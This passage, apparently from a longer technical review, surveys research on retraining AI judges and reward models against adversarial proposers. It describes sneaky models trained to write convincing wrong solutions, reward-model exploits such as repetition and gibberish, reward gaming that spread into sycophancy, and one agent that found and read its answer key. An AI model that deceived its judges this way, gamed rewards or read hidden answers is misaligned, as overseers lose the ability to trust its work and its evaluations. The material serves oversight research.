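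In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to check each solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. A decline would still not be surprising, because the model judge trained on each round's deceptions with the correct labels, while nobody told the human checkers which solutions had fooled them. Retraining a model judge can therefore leave people facing a more skilful deceiver without making them better at resisting it.

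### The cost in accuracy

The helpful proposer achieved only about half the accuracy gain of the one trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful proposer and about 80% for the other. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. The reward rule may explain part of the gap, because it penalises a correct but unconvincing solution as if it were wrong.

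Kim and Lee avoided this drawback by using two models. The solver is trained only to be correct, and the translator then rewrites its solution in a form the judge can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. It is rewarded for being convincing when that answer is correct and penalized when the answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

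Kim and Lee tested the idea with a 7-billion-parameter translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A proposer trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because this proposer did not reason privately before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its accuracy.

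The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing falsehoods in the second round than in the first, but the experiment ended there and included no human checkers. A translation also counted as faithful whenever its final answer matched the solver's. A translator could therefore write a clear proof unrelated to how the solver reached its answer, and that proof would not show whether the solver's reasoning was sound.

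### Learning the attacker's style

Retraining does not always make the judge steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward rule, which penalized the proposer by a fixed amount whenever the correctness of its answer did not match its role. Under this rule, the number of steps the sneaky proposer needed to fool the judge fell between rounds 1 and 3, and rose again only from round 5.

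They suspect that the helpful and sneaky proposers had developed different writing styles. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones wrong, the judge could do well in training by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. A proposer could then fool it by changing style. Under the original rule, a very small classifier could separate the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. The roles stayed easy to separate throughout under the alternative rule.

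A third version dropped the roles and rewarded the proposer only for the judge's score. This version is the closest to ordinary consultancy, because the known answers helped only the judge. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the proposer's solutions were correct, and the judge then trained on examples from the whole run. This drop in correctness generally took longer in later rounds, though one size of judge became somewhat less robust over the rounds. In the pilot study, people did not become significantly better at judging the resulting solutions.

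A judge that has learned to check the mathematics may still have faced only weak attackers in training. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), researchers trained an error-writer in dialogue with a model that diagnoses errors. Its errors were harder for five other models to correct than those of an error-writer trained against a rater, an approach the researchers based on Kirchner's work.

### Attacking reward models without known answers

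Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, retrained judges of general requests, for which there is often no single right answer. In place of labels, they used disagreement between two reward models. Their attacker looks for responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. With R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, its reward is

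R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold

R₁ − C, otherwise

The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same request. C is a constant that keeps the second reward below the first, and λ is usually greater than 1. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 1 with both gets −9.

The attacker started from a model with 8 billion parameters, yet it found flaws in three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the request, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the sampled attacks, depending on the reward model.

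For each new judge, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each made up of an ordinary response and an attack, with the ordinary response marked as better. After two rounds, their attacker no longer fooled the judge. Language models trained against the new judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary judge. Peak quality rose only slightly, so retraining mainly delayed the downturn that Gao and colleagues described.

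The judge does not seem to have become too suspicious of ordinary responses. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, though it fell by about one point on easy chat questions. But adding many more attacks made the resulting language models worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the judge overfitted to them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that high-strength adversarial training had no significant advantage over medium-strength training, although language models trained against hardened judges did better than those trained against an ordinary judge.

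Disagreement between the two reward models is an imperfect substitute for the truth. Greater disagreement went with lower quality on the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70), but the two were almost unrelated on ordinary responses (−0.05). If both models overrate the same bad response, the attacker is not rewarded for finding it, and the error remains after every round. Juries whose members share a bias have the same weakness.

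### Forgetting and cycling

A judge trained only on the latest attacks may forget the earlier ones. Suppose it learns to catch arithmetic slips, so the attacker switches to mixing up units. If the judge then trains only on unit errors, arithmetic slips may start to work again, and the players can repeat this cycle without the judge improving overall.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang designed the training in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) to prevent this. Their judge assesses single steps in a mathematical argument. A generator takes a correct step and tries to turn it into a convincing error. The generator gets +1 if the judge accepts the error, 0 if the judge catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Each trains for five updates while the other stays frozen.

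Half of the judge's examples are correct steps, and the rest are errors from current and past generators. The game also penalises both players for moving far from their starting models and rewards them for varied behaviour. Juneja and colleagues prove that a game with such terms converges to an equilibrium when the players use a suitable learning rule, but they do not claim that their neural networks reach it.

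Other models then used the finished judge to choose among up to five candidates for each step of a solution. The researchers report that this made the models 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than using the strongest earlier judge of the same type. Simple averages of the published scores for four of these models give smaller gains, of about two to three points. The new judge was no better than the strongest rival on the benchmark drawn from the same collection as the training problems, so its advantage came from less familiar problems. Choosing among five candidates also puts very little optimisation pressure on the judge, so these results cannot show how it would withstand a proposer trained against it.

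Keeping old attacks in the training mixture protects the judge, but the proposer may also need to be restarted from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same language model from one generation to the next, it overoptimised again in the second generation, even though the reward model was new, and did not recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth generations. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable method, but it discarded whatever useful skills the model had gained. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted their proposer, so their results do not show that a better judge can correct a proposer that has already learned to deceive.

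### What could replace the known answers

Developers could label a small sample of solutions by hand and hope that the judge generalises, but it may not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included the original 15 and those verdicts did not change, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

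Another option is to derive labels automatically. *SPC* (2025) describes a critic trained against a "sneaky generator" that corrupts single steps. To test whether a corrupted step is wrong, a language model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The pair enters training only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the correct answer and none from the corrupted step do. People don't have to label every step, but someone still has to know which final answers are correct. The filter also excludes errors that a good solver sometimes notices and repairs.

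A judge could also be trained on questions with known answers and then used on questions without them. Kirchner and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that such training could transfer. They trained a separate auditor to recognise exploitation from a reward model's internal activity, and an auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. The attacks also transferred, as an attacker that learned to game rewards for code became more sycophantic too.

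Where labels are scarce, developers may do better to keep some out of training and use them for audits. Zhou kept the known answers out of every prompt and reward, then used them in an audit that revealed the growing gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy. Once developers retrain the judge on audited answers, they need new ones for the next audit. They also have to make sure the players can't access the answers, since one agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found and read its answer key.

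Errors in the labels pass into the next judge, and training can multiply them. Suppose human labellers reliably miss one kind of flaw, which appears in 20 of the first 1,000 wrong solutions. They mark those 2% as correct, and the judge learns to accept the flaw. Training then rewards the proposer for using it, and by the next round 600 of its 1,000 wrong solutions contain it. The same labellers now mark 60% of the wrong solutions as correct, and the new judge learns the mistake more thoroughly than the old one. An audit by the same people would miss the problem, but checkers who could recognise the flaw would find it almost at once because it had become so common.

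Random labelling errors, like a judge's own random errors, mostly just slow learning down. If labellers mark 10% of correct solutions as wrong and 10% of wrong ones as correct, regardless of what the solutions contain, a correct solution is still nine times as likely as a wrong one to be labelled "correct".

Labellers can also be too strict. If they consistently reject an unusual but valid method, the judge learns to reject it and the proposer stops using it. Later rounds then contain few examples of the method, so better labellers would have little chance to correct the judge.
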